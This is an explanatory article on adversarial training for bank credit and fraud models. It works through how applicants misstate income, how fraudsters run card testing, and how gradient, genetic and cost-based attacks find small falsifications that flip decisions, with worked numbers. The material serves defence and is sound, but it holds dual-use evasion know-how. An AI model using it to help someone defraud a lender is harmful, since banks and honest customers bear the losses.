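# Adversarial Training for Credit and Fraud Models in Banking

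## Credit and fraud models, and how people manipulate them

Banks use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan and which card payments to stop. The models rely on information people submit, and some people falsify or carefully choose that information to change the result. For example, a borrower might overstate their income, or a thief with a stolen card might keep each payment small enough to look like ordinary shopping.

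Adversarial training is a technique for making a machine-learning model harder to fool in this way. The modeller alters copies of past records as a dishonest person might, then trains the model on them with their true outcomes attached, usually alongside the originals. For example, if a past borrower earned €28,000 and defaulted, the modeller makes a copy that lists the income as €34,000 but is still marked as a default. With enough such copies, the model comes to depend less on a figure that anyone can inflate. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient, though it requires extra computing and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered data. But Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, call it "a highly incomplete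 defense" because training against one type of alteration typically gives no guarantee against another.

### From a score to a decision

A credit model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default. Its inputs are the applicant's stated income and job, the amount requested, existing debts, and usually a credit bureau's record of past repayments. The bank fits the model to old loans whose outcomes it knows.

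A fraud model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. The amount, time and merchant mean little on their own, since a €900 purchase may be routine for one customer and very odd for another. Fraud detection therefore usually uses aggregated features, as Lunghi and colleagues explain. These are numbers that combine many past payments, such as a card's average spending over the last month.

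Neither number is a decision until the bank sets a threshold. For a loan, simple arithmetic gives a starting point. Let *p* be the estimated probability of default, *g* the bank's gain if the borrower repays, and *L* its loss if the borrower doesn't. Lending pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the bank gains €500 when a loan is repaid and loses €9,500 when the borrower defaults, it should lend only when the probability of default, *p*, is below 5%. For payments, the bank weighs the money at risk against the cost of refusing an honest customer, and must also consider how many alerts its investigators can review in a day.

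An applicant just over a lender's cutoff, with an estimated default risk of 5.4%, may need to lower that estimate by only half a percentage point to be approved. People do respond to cutoffs this way. Mikhed, Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Debtor income manipulation in consumer credit contracts*, studied a policy change that made insolvent debtors repay more once their income passed an arbitrary line. Some debtors lowered their reported income to just below it. They understated their income because the rule favored lower incomes, whereas a loan applicant would overstate it.

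### Measuring a model when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of records that a model classifies correctly, is a nearly useless measure of a fraud model. HousingWire (2026) reported an estimate by the property-data company Cotality that about one in 129 US mortgage applications in the first quarter of 2026 showed signs of fraud. Those signs don't prove fraud, but the rate is realistic enough to use in an example. The example has 10,000 applications, of which 80 are fraudulent, and compares a model that flags nothing with a useful model at two thresholds.

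| | Frauds caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 80 | 0 | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Useful model, strict threshold | 60 of 80 | 99 | 98.8% | 75% | 1% | 38% |
| Useful model, looser threshold | 68 of 80 | 298 | 96.9% | 85% | 3% | 19% |

The model that flags no records has the highest accuracy. Recall is the share of frauds a model catches, the false-positive rate is the share of honest records it flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are fraudulent.

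Two common measures summarise a model's performance across all thresholds. ROC AUC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate as the threshold loosens. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random bad case as riskier than a random good one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. PR-AUC summarises the curve of precision against recall, and random guessing gives a value equal to the fraud rate, here 0.008. A PR-AUC of 0.30 may look low, but it is nearly forty times the value for guessing.

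ROC AUC can make a fraud model look better than it is, because honest records are so numerous. In the example, moving from the strict threshold to the looser one raises the false-positive rate by only two percentage points, but it halves precision and triples the number of honest people flagged. Many fraud researchers therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 75% recall at a 1% rate in the example. This measure comes closest to how a bank works, because a bank first decides how many false alarms it can tolerate and then tries to catch as much fraud as possible.

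Researchers first compute these figures on clean examples, meaning records as the bank collected them. The result is the model's clean performance. A model with excellent clean performance can still fail badly once people alter their records.

### What European banks use

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), published in the ECB's supervision newsletter in November 2025, reported that the use of AI for both credit scoring and fraud detection rose between 2023 and 2024. The ECB and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that used AI for one or both purposes.

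The annex to the newsletter, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), reports that ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of all supervised banks with such a system in production. Ten used AI for fraud detection, about 26% of all supervised banks with an AI fraud system in production. These figures imply that, of the 110 banks that reported for 2024, roughly 15 had AI credit scoring and roughly 38 had AI fraud detection. AI in some form is far more common. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said that more than 85% of large supervised banks use it.

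The number of banks that use AI for credit scoring depends on how AI is defined. Traditional scorecards often use logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers logistic regression. A wider definition of AI would probably add many more banks to the count. The manipulation problem is the same under either definition, since an inflated income raises the score in a simple formula too.

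The 13 banks in the workshop sample mainly used tree-based models for both credit and fraud, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. None used generative AI for either task. The ECB annex lists gradient boosting as a typical technique in fraud detection. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether stated income exceeds €30,000, and outputs a number. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The total therefore changes in steps. Raising income from €29,900 to €30,100 may change the score, while raising it by another €5,000 may not. These steps complicate adversarial training, because researchers designed its standard form for neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly.

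None of the 13 banks lets a model continue learning after deployment. This keeps the model stable and auditable, but it also means that anyone probing the model between updates is testing a system that doesn't change.

### Misstated incomes and tested cards

A loan applicant controls only a few of a credit model's inputs. Researchers call these inputs mutable features, and stated income is the obvious example. A repayment history at a credit bureau is much harder to change. Gallo (2021) describes online lending platforms whose risk-rating models relied partly on self-reported income and length of employment.

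There is good evidence that applicants overstate their incomes. *The prevalence and impact of misstated incomes on mortgage loan applications* (Blackburn and Vermilyea, 2012) compared the stated and actual incomes of US home buyers. Its results for 2005 and 2006 are consistent with the average application overstating income by 15 to 20%. *Fraudulent income overstatement on mortgage applications during the credit expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2017) found zip codes where income grew faster on mortgage applications than in tax records from 2002 to 2005. The paper attributes the gap to fraud rather than to better-paid buyers. Both findings come from the era of the "liar loan", when many lenders barely checked incomes, so they are a poor guide to the rate today.

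But the practice continues. Income misrepresentation accounted for 46% of fraud findings through 2024 at Fannie Mae, which buys a large share of US mortgages from lenders, according to Cotality's *National overview* (2025). In a British survey for the fraud-prevention service Cifas (2024), 16% of adults said that they or someone they knew had misled a mortgage lender about their salary. Including people they knew probably inflates that figure a good deal. When Cifas asked people about their own conduct, in *Fraud acceptance hits tipping point* (2026), 8% admitted to first-party fraud, which means lying about their own identity or circumstances for gain, on anything from mortgages to council tax.

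Most applicants misstate a few fields once and then wait for the answer, but there are exceptions. Fannie Mae's *Mortgage Fraud Prevention* lists an excessive number of submissions to an automated underwriting system as a red flag. One plausible reason for this pattern is that somebody is changing the figures until the system approves the application.

Repeated attempts are normal with payments. In card testing, fraudsters attempt zero- or low-value payments with stolen card details to find out which cards are active (J.P. Morgan, *What is card testing?*). Criminals have run this as a service for one another. In 2023, US prosecutors charged the alleged operator of Try2Check, a site where sellers of stolen cards could check their stock in bulk. The site allegedly ran at least 17 million checks in the 13 months from September 2021 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Cybercriminal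 Network Fueling the Global Stolen Credit Card Trade is Dismantled*). No court had ruled on these allegations.

A card test mainly reveals whether a card works, not how a fraud model separates genuine payments from fraudulent ones. But attackers can learn from refusals, and J.P. Morgan advises merchants to limit how much refusals reveal. Lunghi and colleagues outline how a more ambitious fraudster might obtain a number of cards, make many payments, and work out from the results what the model accepts as genuine. The bank would block some of the cards, but with enough of them the fraudster might get past a detector that isn't state of the art.

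That would be expensive, because every card costs money and automatic checks limit how often anyone can use it. The feedback is also unreliable, because an approved payment may still lead to a block after an investigator reviews it. The model also judges each payment against the card's own history, so what someone learns from one card may not apply to the next.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

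In machine learning, an adversarial example is a record that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives the wrong answer, while the true label stays the same. An inflated income fits this definition because the borrower's real chance of repaying hasn't changed. Paying off a credit card before applying for a mortgage may improve the score just as much, but it doesn't fit because it also makes the applicant more likely to repay.

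Evasion means using an altered input to get past a finished model. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns. Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the more pressing danger in fraud detection because the training data are generally not available online, and even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough payments to matter among the huge number a bank processes daily. They add that fewer payments might be enough if a bank retrains often and gives recent data heavy weight.

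Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attacker white-box if they have full knowledge of the model and its training data, black-box if they have little or none and can at most submit inputs and observe the results, and gray-box if they are somewhere in between. A common gray-box assumption in finance is that the attacker knows which features the model uses and has data resembling the bank's own. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can succeed with fairly few queries, typically under a thousand. Although software with free access to a model can easily make that many queries, it is a lot for someone who has to pay for stolen cards and risks losing one with each attempt.

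Most research on adversarial training relies on attacks computed in a laboratory, often with full knowledge of the model. The real cases above required neither such calculations nor such knowledge, and the same seems to be true outside banking. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The identity-verification company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using methods such as wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence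 of any real attacker using gradients, the calculations behind most white-box attacks.

The case for still studying computed attacks is that they show how a model performs against the worst possible attacker. A model that withstands a white-box attack should also withstand weaker attackers who make the same kinds of changes. But if a bank prepares for an attacker who never appears, it still gets more false alarms and misses more ordinary fraud. Lunghi and colleagues see a risk of error in both directions. Much depends on how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat, which they leave as an open question.

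## Constructing adversarial applications and transactions

To make an adversarial example, a bank starts with a past default or fraud that its model catches, then looks for an altered version that the model would miss. The bank needs a list of the changes a dishonest person could make and a method for searching among them. Most search methods come from image recognition, where a program can change any pixel slightly and still have a valid image. Changes to a loan application are more constrained, because a loan can't be part car loan and part mortgage, and its monthly instalment has to match its size.

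### Allowed changes

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, sort the rules for a valid record into four kinds:

- Mutability: which fields the attacker can change.
- Boundaries: the lowest and highest value of each field.
- Type: whether a field holds a category, a whole number or any number.
- Relations: how fields depend on one another. For example, an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

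Much of this research uses the published loan records of Lending Club, a US platform where individuals funded loans to other individuals. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) lists 94 boundaries, 19 fields that a borrower can't change and 10 relations for that data.

Researchers restrict changes to mutable features with a mask, a list that has a 1 for each mutable feature and a 0 for every other feature. Multiplying a proposed change by the mask, entry by entry, removes any change the applicant couldn't make. Suppose the features are debt ratio, card utilisation (the share of a card limit in use) and past arrears, and the applicant can misstate only the first two. The mask (1, 1, 0) then turns a proposed change of (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) into (−0.1, −0.1, 0).

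Studies disagree about what an applicant can change. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth et al., 2026) allows changes to income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and zip code. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi et al., 2026) lets a borrower alter self-reported fields such as income, loan amount, purpose and term, but not credit-bureau records. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) treats 28 of 33 home-loan features as changeable at a cost, including scores from outside agencies.

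Whether an applicant can change a figure depends on where the lender gets it. A card balance that the applicant types in is mutable, while the same balance from a credit bureau mostly isn't. A bank knows where its own figures come from, so it can write a better mask than an outside researcher can. If the mask lets too few features change, the bank will miss a real weakness, and if it lets too many change, the bank will train its model to distrust information that nobody can fake.

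Categorical fields need their own check. Software usually stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so a card type might be (1, 0, 0) for Visa and (0, 1, 0) for Mastercard. An attack designed for images may produce (0.7, 0.4, 0.1), which matches no card type. The usual repair sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. AURORA, a testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, applies this repair and rounds fields that must hold whole numbers. It also marks a record as invalid if a category has an entry other than 0 or 1, two 1s, or no 1.

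### The instalment rule and the repair step

In the Lending Club data, the monthly instalment *I* follows from the loan amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *T*:

*I* = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)^*T* / ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If the attacker lowers the loan to 9,000, the record must also show an instalment of 298.93. A record with the smaller loan and the old instalment is inconsistent, and a lender's system could reject it before the model scores it.

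A real applicant would rarely make this mistake, because the lender's software calculates the instalment. The rule constrains the search algorithm, which would otherwise change the loan and the instalment independently, each in whichever direction helps the attack.

Zeng and colleagues build the repair into every step of the search:

1. The attack method proposes a change Δ to the current record *x*ₜ.
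2. The mask *m* cancels changes to immutable features.
3. A first projection trims the result so that it stays within the perturbation budget around the original record *x*.
4. A second projection repairs the record, for example by overwriting the instalment with the value that the formula gives.

In symbols, with ⊙ for multiplication field by field,

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Repair(Trim(*x*ₜ + *m* ⊙ Δ, *x*)).

Running an ordinary attack and discarding the invalid records afterwards leaves very few successful adversarial examples. On Lending Club data, Zeng and colleagues had an average of 3.7 valid successes after filtering, compared with 2,832.3 when they masked and repaired at each step.

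Because the repair comes last, it can push a field back outside the budget, so a careful implementation checks the finished record again. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, count an attack as successful only if the record satisfies every rule, stays within the budget and is misclassified by the model.

An altered record may need a different label even if it is valid. A borrower who defaulted on a loan of 10,000 might have repaid one of 9,000. Kireev and colleagues don't require the true class to stay the same, since they treat any change that the attacker can afford and that achieves the attacker's goal as a threat. This is reasonable for measuring attacks but riskier for adversarial training, because the altered record keeps its old label.

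Some datasets come without written rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them automatically as "denial constraints", which are combinations of facts that can't all hold for a pair of records. For loans, one rule might be that if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger loan can't have the smaller instalment. The method tolerates a few violations when looking for rules because real databases contain errors. To build an attack, it first finds a record that fools the model, then uses a solver to find a nearby record that obeys the extracted rules. Automatic extraction saves work, but a pattern that holds only by coincidence in past data could rule out something a fraudster can do, so somebody who knows the business should review the rules.

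### Budgets in distance and in money

The usual budget limits the change in each scaled feature *i* to ε, so that |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε. A small ε keeps changes to an image invisible to people, but in finance ε is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how the researcher scaled the data.

Niewzwaag and colleagues set ε to 0.1, as do Zeng and colleagues, but the two limits aren't comparable because the fields are scaled differently. Niewzwaag and colleagues scale each numeric field to run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a tenth of the field's range. Zeng and colleagues measure each field in standard deviations, so 0.1 is a tenth of one standard deviation. In the Lending Club sample that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, annual income has a standard deviation of about $61,600 and runs from zero to $8.7 million before cleaning. An applicant could therefore add about $6,200 under the standard-deviation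 scaling and up to $870,000 under the range scaling. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, which presumably made their limit much smaller than $870,000.

The problem is worse for one-hot encoded categories. If ε is 0.1, the active entry can fall only to 0.9 and the others can rise only to 0.1, so repairing the record always restores the original category. The budget therefore implicitly rules out changing the device or card type, which may be the easiest change for a fraudster to make.

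Kireev and colleagues replace distance with cost. Each change to a feature has a price *c*ᵢ, and the attacker can afford any combination whose total is within a budget *B*:

*c*₁(*x*₁, *x*′₁) + *c*₂(*x*₂, *x*′₂) + … + *c*ₙ(*x*ₙ, *x*′ₙ) ≤ *B*

For online payments, they put the cost of appearing to use a different type of device at $0.10, a different email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20. The card figure comes from darknet prices. An attacker with $10 can change the device and the email domain but not the card, while one with $30 can change all three for $20.30. Their prices for home-loan applications include $10 for a new phone number, $100 for temporarily putting a car in someone's name and $1,000 for a change that needs forged documents, such as a fake diploma. Prices can also differ by direction, so raising a value in the application may cost more than lowering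 it.

A money budget also takes profit into account. If *g* is what the attacker gains and *τ* is the smallest profit the attacker will accept, the attack is worthwhile only if it costs at most *g* − *τ*. Alterations that cost $20.30 lose money on a $15 payment but leave a profit of $1,979.70 on a $2,000 payment. A limit on distance doesn't distinguish between these two attacks, though the bank would lose far more from the second.

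The weak point is the assumed cost of changing each feature. Kireev and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of stated income costs the applicant a dollar. But lying on an unchecked form costs nothing, and a forged payslip probably costs about the same whether it adds $2,000 or $20,000. They argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on these costs, since a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. But setting the bound very low assumes a very powerful attacker, and the bank may then give up useful features unnecessarily. Kireev and colleagues also acknowledge that their defence depends on strong assumptions about the attacker's costs, budget and gains.

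Money is still a better unit than standard deviations for setting an attacker's budget in finance. A fraud team can check the price of a stolen card and dispute the resulting budget, but it can't look up what a tenth of a standard deviation is worth to a criminal. Zeng and colleagues themselves describe their ε as a stress test and recommend that future work use budgets based on money.

### Following the gradient

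Consider a small credit model with three features:

logit = −2.5 + 2 × debt ratio + 3 × card utilisation + 4 × past arrears

The estimated default risk is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). An applicant with the values (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) has a logit of 0.2 and a default risk of 55%, so a lender with a 50% cut-off refuses the loan. Suppose this is an old record of someone who defaulted, and the lender doesn't verify the debts and card use that applicants report.

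Gradient attacks begin with the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about a record. For a borrower who defaulted, the loss is −ln *p*, which grows as the predicted risk *p* falls. The gradient lists how quickly the loss changes as each feature increases. For this applicant it is (*p* − 1) × (2, 3, 4), or about (−0.90, −1.35, −1.80). All three are negative, so lowering any feature increases the loss.

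The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the direction of each number and takes one step of size ε:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · *m* ⊙ sign(gradient)

With ε = 0.1 and the mask (1, 1, 0), the debt ratio falls to 0.3 and card utilisation to 0.4. The logit drops to −0.3 and the risk to 43%, so the lender approves the loan. Without the mask, the attack would also have erased the arrears and lowered the risk to 33%, making the model seem easier to fool than it is.

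The same formula would raise the predicted risk if applied to the record of someone who repaid, which no applicant would want. In their experiments, Simonetto and colleagues therefore attack only records from the class that somebody has a motive to disguise, such as bad loans, and only if the model classifies them correctly.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and trimming the result to the budget:

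*x*ₜ₊₁ = Trim(*x*ₜ + α · *m* ⊙ sign(gradient at *x*ₜ), *x*)

Niewzwaag and colleagues run PGD for 40 steps with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. In the small model, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so PGD reaches (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) after ten steps and stays there, doing no better than FGSM. The same should hold for any logistic regression, and the one Niewzwaag and colleagues tested had a ROC AUC of 0.862 under both attacks. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, and PGD's small steps can follow changes that a single large step would miss.

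DeepFool asks a different question: what is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? It treats the model as a straight line near the current record and moves directly to the cut-off. If *f* is the logit, measured so that the cut-off is at zero, and ∇*f* is its gradient over the mutable features, the step is

−*f*(*x*) · ∇*f* / ‖∇*f*‖²

where ‖∇*f*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. For the applicant above, that is −0.2 × (2, 3) / 13, or about (−0.031, −0.046). The step lands exactly on the cut-off, so the method goes slightly further, by 2.5% in the settings of Niewzwaag and colleagues. The debt ratio becomes 0.368, card utilisation 0.453 and the risk 49.9%. For a neural network, the method repeats the calculation until the decision changes. DeepFool needs no ε, which makes it a good way to find applicants who are a small lie away from approval. But its examples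 barely cross the line, so a slight change to the model or the cut-off can undo them.

Salt-and-pepper noise picks a share of the values at random and sets each to its minimum or maximum, without using the gradient. Niewzwaag and colleagues alter 10% of values, restrict the changes to mutable fields, and replace categories with other valid ones. Setting the applicant's card utilisation to 0 would lower the default risk to 21%, while setting it to 1 would raise the risk to 85%. An applicant wouldn't choose a change that raises the risk, so this is closer to a test of corrupted data than to an attack. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' experiments, the noise made all three models predict more defaults, whereas FGSM and PGD made them predict fewer.

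### CAPGD and CAA

The small example has no relations between fields, but real loan data does, and plain PGD can break them. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network using 4,000 Lending Club records. PGD fooled the model on 22.2% of them, but none of the altered records was valid. Using a mathematical solver to repair the records didn't help, either because the repaired records no longer fooled the model or because the solver found no valid record close enough.

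Their remedy was to make rule-breaking costly during the search. A penalty measures how far a record is from obeying each rule. For the rule *a* ≤ *b*, the penalty is *a* − *b* when *a* is larger and zero otherwise. For *a* = *b*, it is the gap between them. An application that lowers the loan to 9,000 but keeps the instalment of 332.14 therefore has a penalty of 33.21, before any scaling. The attack then tries to increase

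loss − sum of penalties

so it looks for records that are both misleading and valid. This version, constrained PGD, produced valid successes for 9.85% of the records.

Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes four further changes:

- **Step size.** The attack starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the objective, or if the best result hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size hasn't changed either.
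- **Momentum.** Each move combines 75% of the newly calculated step with 25% of the previous move, which helps the search keep going in a useful direction.
- **Repair at every step.** If a rule fixes one field in terms of others, as with the instalment, the attack recalculates that field before continuing.
- **Two starting points.** One run starts from the original record and another from a random point within the budget, in case the first gets stuck among invalid records.

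With *z* for the record after an ordinary trimmed gradient step, the update is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Repair(Trim(*x*ₜ + 0.75(*z* − *x*ₜ) + 0.25(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁), *x*)).

MoEvA2, also from the 2021 paper, is a slower method for applications where the previous one fails. It is a genetic algorithm that makes many copies of the original record, mixes and mutates their mutable fields, and keeps the best candidates for the next round. It judges candidates on the model's predicted risk, the distance from the original and the total penalty together. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients. On 4,000 records where plain PGD had failed, it found valid adversarial examples for 97.48%.

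Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then tries MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD fails. The table gives results from Simonetto and colleagues for five kinds of neural network on Lending Club data. Each figure is the share of bad loans that the model still catches under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. A loan also counts as caught if the attack produces only an invalid record.

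| Neural network | No attack | CAPGD without repair at each step | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 38.3% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 30.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Repair made a clear difference on the credit data but almost none on the phishing and hospital data in the same experiments, probably because credit records contain exact formulas, such as the instalment rule, that a gradient step almost always breaks. CAA was also faster than MoEvA2 alone, taking 10 to 83 seconds per model on the loan data compared with 49 to 124.

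STG held up far better than the others. It learns to ignore many features, so it may rely mostly on ones the borrower can't change. But an attack can also fail because the search was poor. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the distance limit from 1 to 5, the share of bad loans that STG caught rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The larger limit allows everything the smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't have become weaker, and the rise means that the search worked less well in the larger space.

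These methods all tailor the alteration to one record. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) instead looks for a single change that works on many records while respecting the rules, and tests this on loan data, among other datasets. That seems closer to how a trick would spread in practice, with one person finding what works and telling others.

### Search without gradients

Gradient attacks don't work on decision trees because a tree's output is flat between steps, so its gradient there is zero. Genetic search still works. One such method, MoEvA2, found valid adversarial examples for 41.5% of the Lending Club records it tried against a random forest, which combines many trees.

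Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted three other gradient-free methods to fraud detection. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing a field slightly and measuring how the score changes. Boundary and HopSkipJump start from a record that the model accepts and move it towards the fraudulent original while trying to keep it accepted.

These attacks did poorly at first because the software treated a payment as genuine once its fraud score dropped below 0.5. But fraud is so rare that banks often set the threshold much lower. If the threshold is 0.05, an attack that stops at a score of 0.3 fails. Cartella and colleagues fixed this by giving the algorithms the real threshold.

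The cut-off matters just as much for loans, because a bank that tests its model at the wrong one will misjudge which applicants can cheat it. The applicant in the small model got past a 50% cut-off by changing two figures by 0.1 each. With a 5% cut-off, the lender would refuse the same applicant even if they claimed no debt and no card use, since their estimated risk would still be 11%. But an applicant whose estimated risk starts at 5.4% could get below 5% by understating card utilisation by less than three percentage points.

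Cartella and colleagues also changed how the algorithms measure distance, so that changes to fields that investigators often check count for more. The attacks then altered up to 64% fewer of these fields. Human review therefore catches less if attackers know which fields the reviewers check.

The search designed by Kireev and colleagues changes one field at a time, always picking the change that improves the model's score most per dollar while keeping the total cost within the budget. For numeric fields, it tries only values on a grid. A coarse grid makes the search faster but may miss a cheaper change.

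Suppose that, in the small model, lowering the stated debt ratio costs €50 per 0.1 and lowering card utilisation costs €150 per 0.1. With a grid spacing of 0.05, the best first move is to cut the debt ratio from 0.4 to 0.25. This costs €75, reduces the default risk to 47.5% and is enough for approval.

| Attack | Debt ratio | Card utilisation | Past arrears | Default risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
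| None | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 55.0% | €0 |
| FGSM or PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.1 | 42.6% | €200 |
| DeepFool | 0.368 | 0.453 | 0.1 | 49.9% | €87 |
| Cheapest-first search | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 47.5% | €75 |

The cheapest of these attacks exceeds the per-feature limit of 0.1, so a bank that trained its model only on examples within that limit would have left out the change this applicant would prefer.

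In experiments on online payments, the cheapest-first search succeeded more often than a cost-weighted version of PGD and found cheaper attacks. Against a neural network, the search's attacks cost on average 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. Across all the models that Kireev and colleagues tested, they cost on average 80% more. The typical attack was as cheap as possible, but a few cost over a hundred times the minimum.

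The search is too slow for adversarial training, which needs fresh examples in bulk, because it evaluates the model thousands of times and can take seconds per record. Kireev and colleagues therefore train with PGD and a looser version of the money budget. This version lets categories take fractional values and, when a set of changes costs too much, shrinks the changes until the total fits. Some of the resulting records could never exist, but the modeller can produce them quickly and keep the slower search for testing the finished model.

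## Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples

Once a bank can alter old records so that its model misjudges them, it can train the model on those records too. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss on past loans or payments as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same with a loss that also counts the altered records:

mixed loss = (1 − λ) × clean loss + λ × adversarial loss

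The clean loss is the average over records as the bank collected them. The adversarial loss is the average over altered records, each with its true label. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the altered records count. At λ = 0 the formula describes ordinary training, and at λ = 1 the model trains only on altered records.

Take the small credit model again, with its logit of −2.5 + 2 × debt ratio + 3 × card utilisation + 4 × past arrears. For the borrower with the values (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), who defaulted, the estimated risk of 55% gives a clean loss of −ln 0.55 = 0.598. Understating the first two figures by 0.1 each cuts the risk to 43% and raises the loss to 0.854. With λ = 0.2, the mixed loss is

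0.8 × 0.598 + 0.2 × 0.854 = 0.649.

The extra 0.051 comes entirely from what this borrower could gain by lying, so training on the mixed loss favours weights that reduce that gain.

### The training loop

For a logistic regression or a neural network, training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of past records with known outcomes, for example 32 loans.
2. Pick some of them and run an attack such as PGD against the model as it stands at that moment, changing only mutable features and repairing the result.
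3. Keep the true labels. A loan that defaulted stays a default, however good the altered application looks.
4. Calculate the clean loss and the adversarial loss, and mix them.
5. Move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the mixed loss.
6. Draw the next batch and start again.

With θ for the model's weights and η for a small step size, step 5 is

θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the mixed loss with respect to θ).

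This calculation usually treats the altered values as fixed numbers. The new weights are therefore fitted to the attack just made and don't account for how an attacker would respond to them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes this limitation in its own method. It also reports trying smoother attacks that let training account for the attacker's response, but these improved the model's performance on clean examples much less than the original method did.

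The modeller also has to decide when to stop training. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, validation error had levelled off on clean examples but was still changing on adversarial ones, so they used the adversarial error to choose the stopping point. A bank that monitors only clean performance could easily stop too early.

### Why the attacks must be renewed

Each alteration exploits the weights of one particular model, and training changes those weights. Altering some records once and adding them to the training data is simpler than generating new alterations during training, but the old alterations may stop causing errors as the weights change.

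At the earlier prices of €50 per 0.1 for the debt ratio and €150 per 0.1 for card utilisation, a euro spent falsifying the debt ratio lowers the small model's logit by 0.004, compared with 0.002 for card utilisation. A cost-conscious borrower therefore understates debt, so the bank's first set of altered records contains understated debts. Suppose that training on them cuts the weight on the debt ratio from 2 to 0.9. A euro spent falsifying the debt ratio then lowers the logit by only 0.0018, and falsifying card utilisation becomes more cost-effective. If the bank keeps training on the old set, it will keep correcting a weakness it has mostly fixed, and the model may rely even more on card utilisation.

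A logistic regression is a partial exception when the budget lets each feature change by at most ε. The worst alteration depends only on the sign of each weight, so old examples remain the worst ones until a weight changes sign. Neural networks lack this stability. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, a study of card fraud at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) note that an adversarial example made before training is probably very different from one made afterwards.

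Not all researchers generate new adversarial examples after every batch. Melo and colleagues work in rounds, attacking part of the training data, updating the model, then attacking again. Niewzwaag and colleagues combine 80% clean samples with 20% adversarial ones, but their description of the method doesn't mention generating new ones as the model changes. If they used a fixed set, their procedure is closer to ordinary data augmentation, and good results against the same attack may be little evidence that the model can withstand an attacker who studies it after training.

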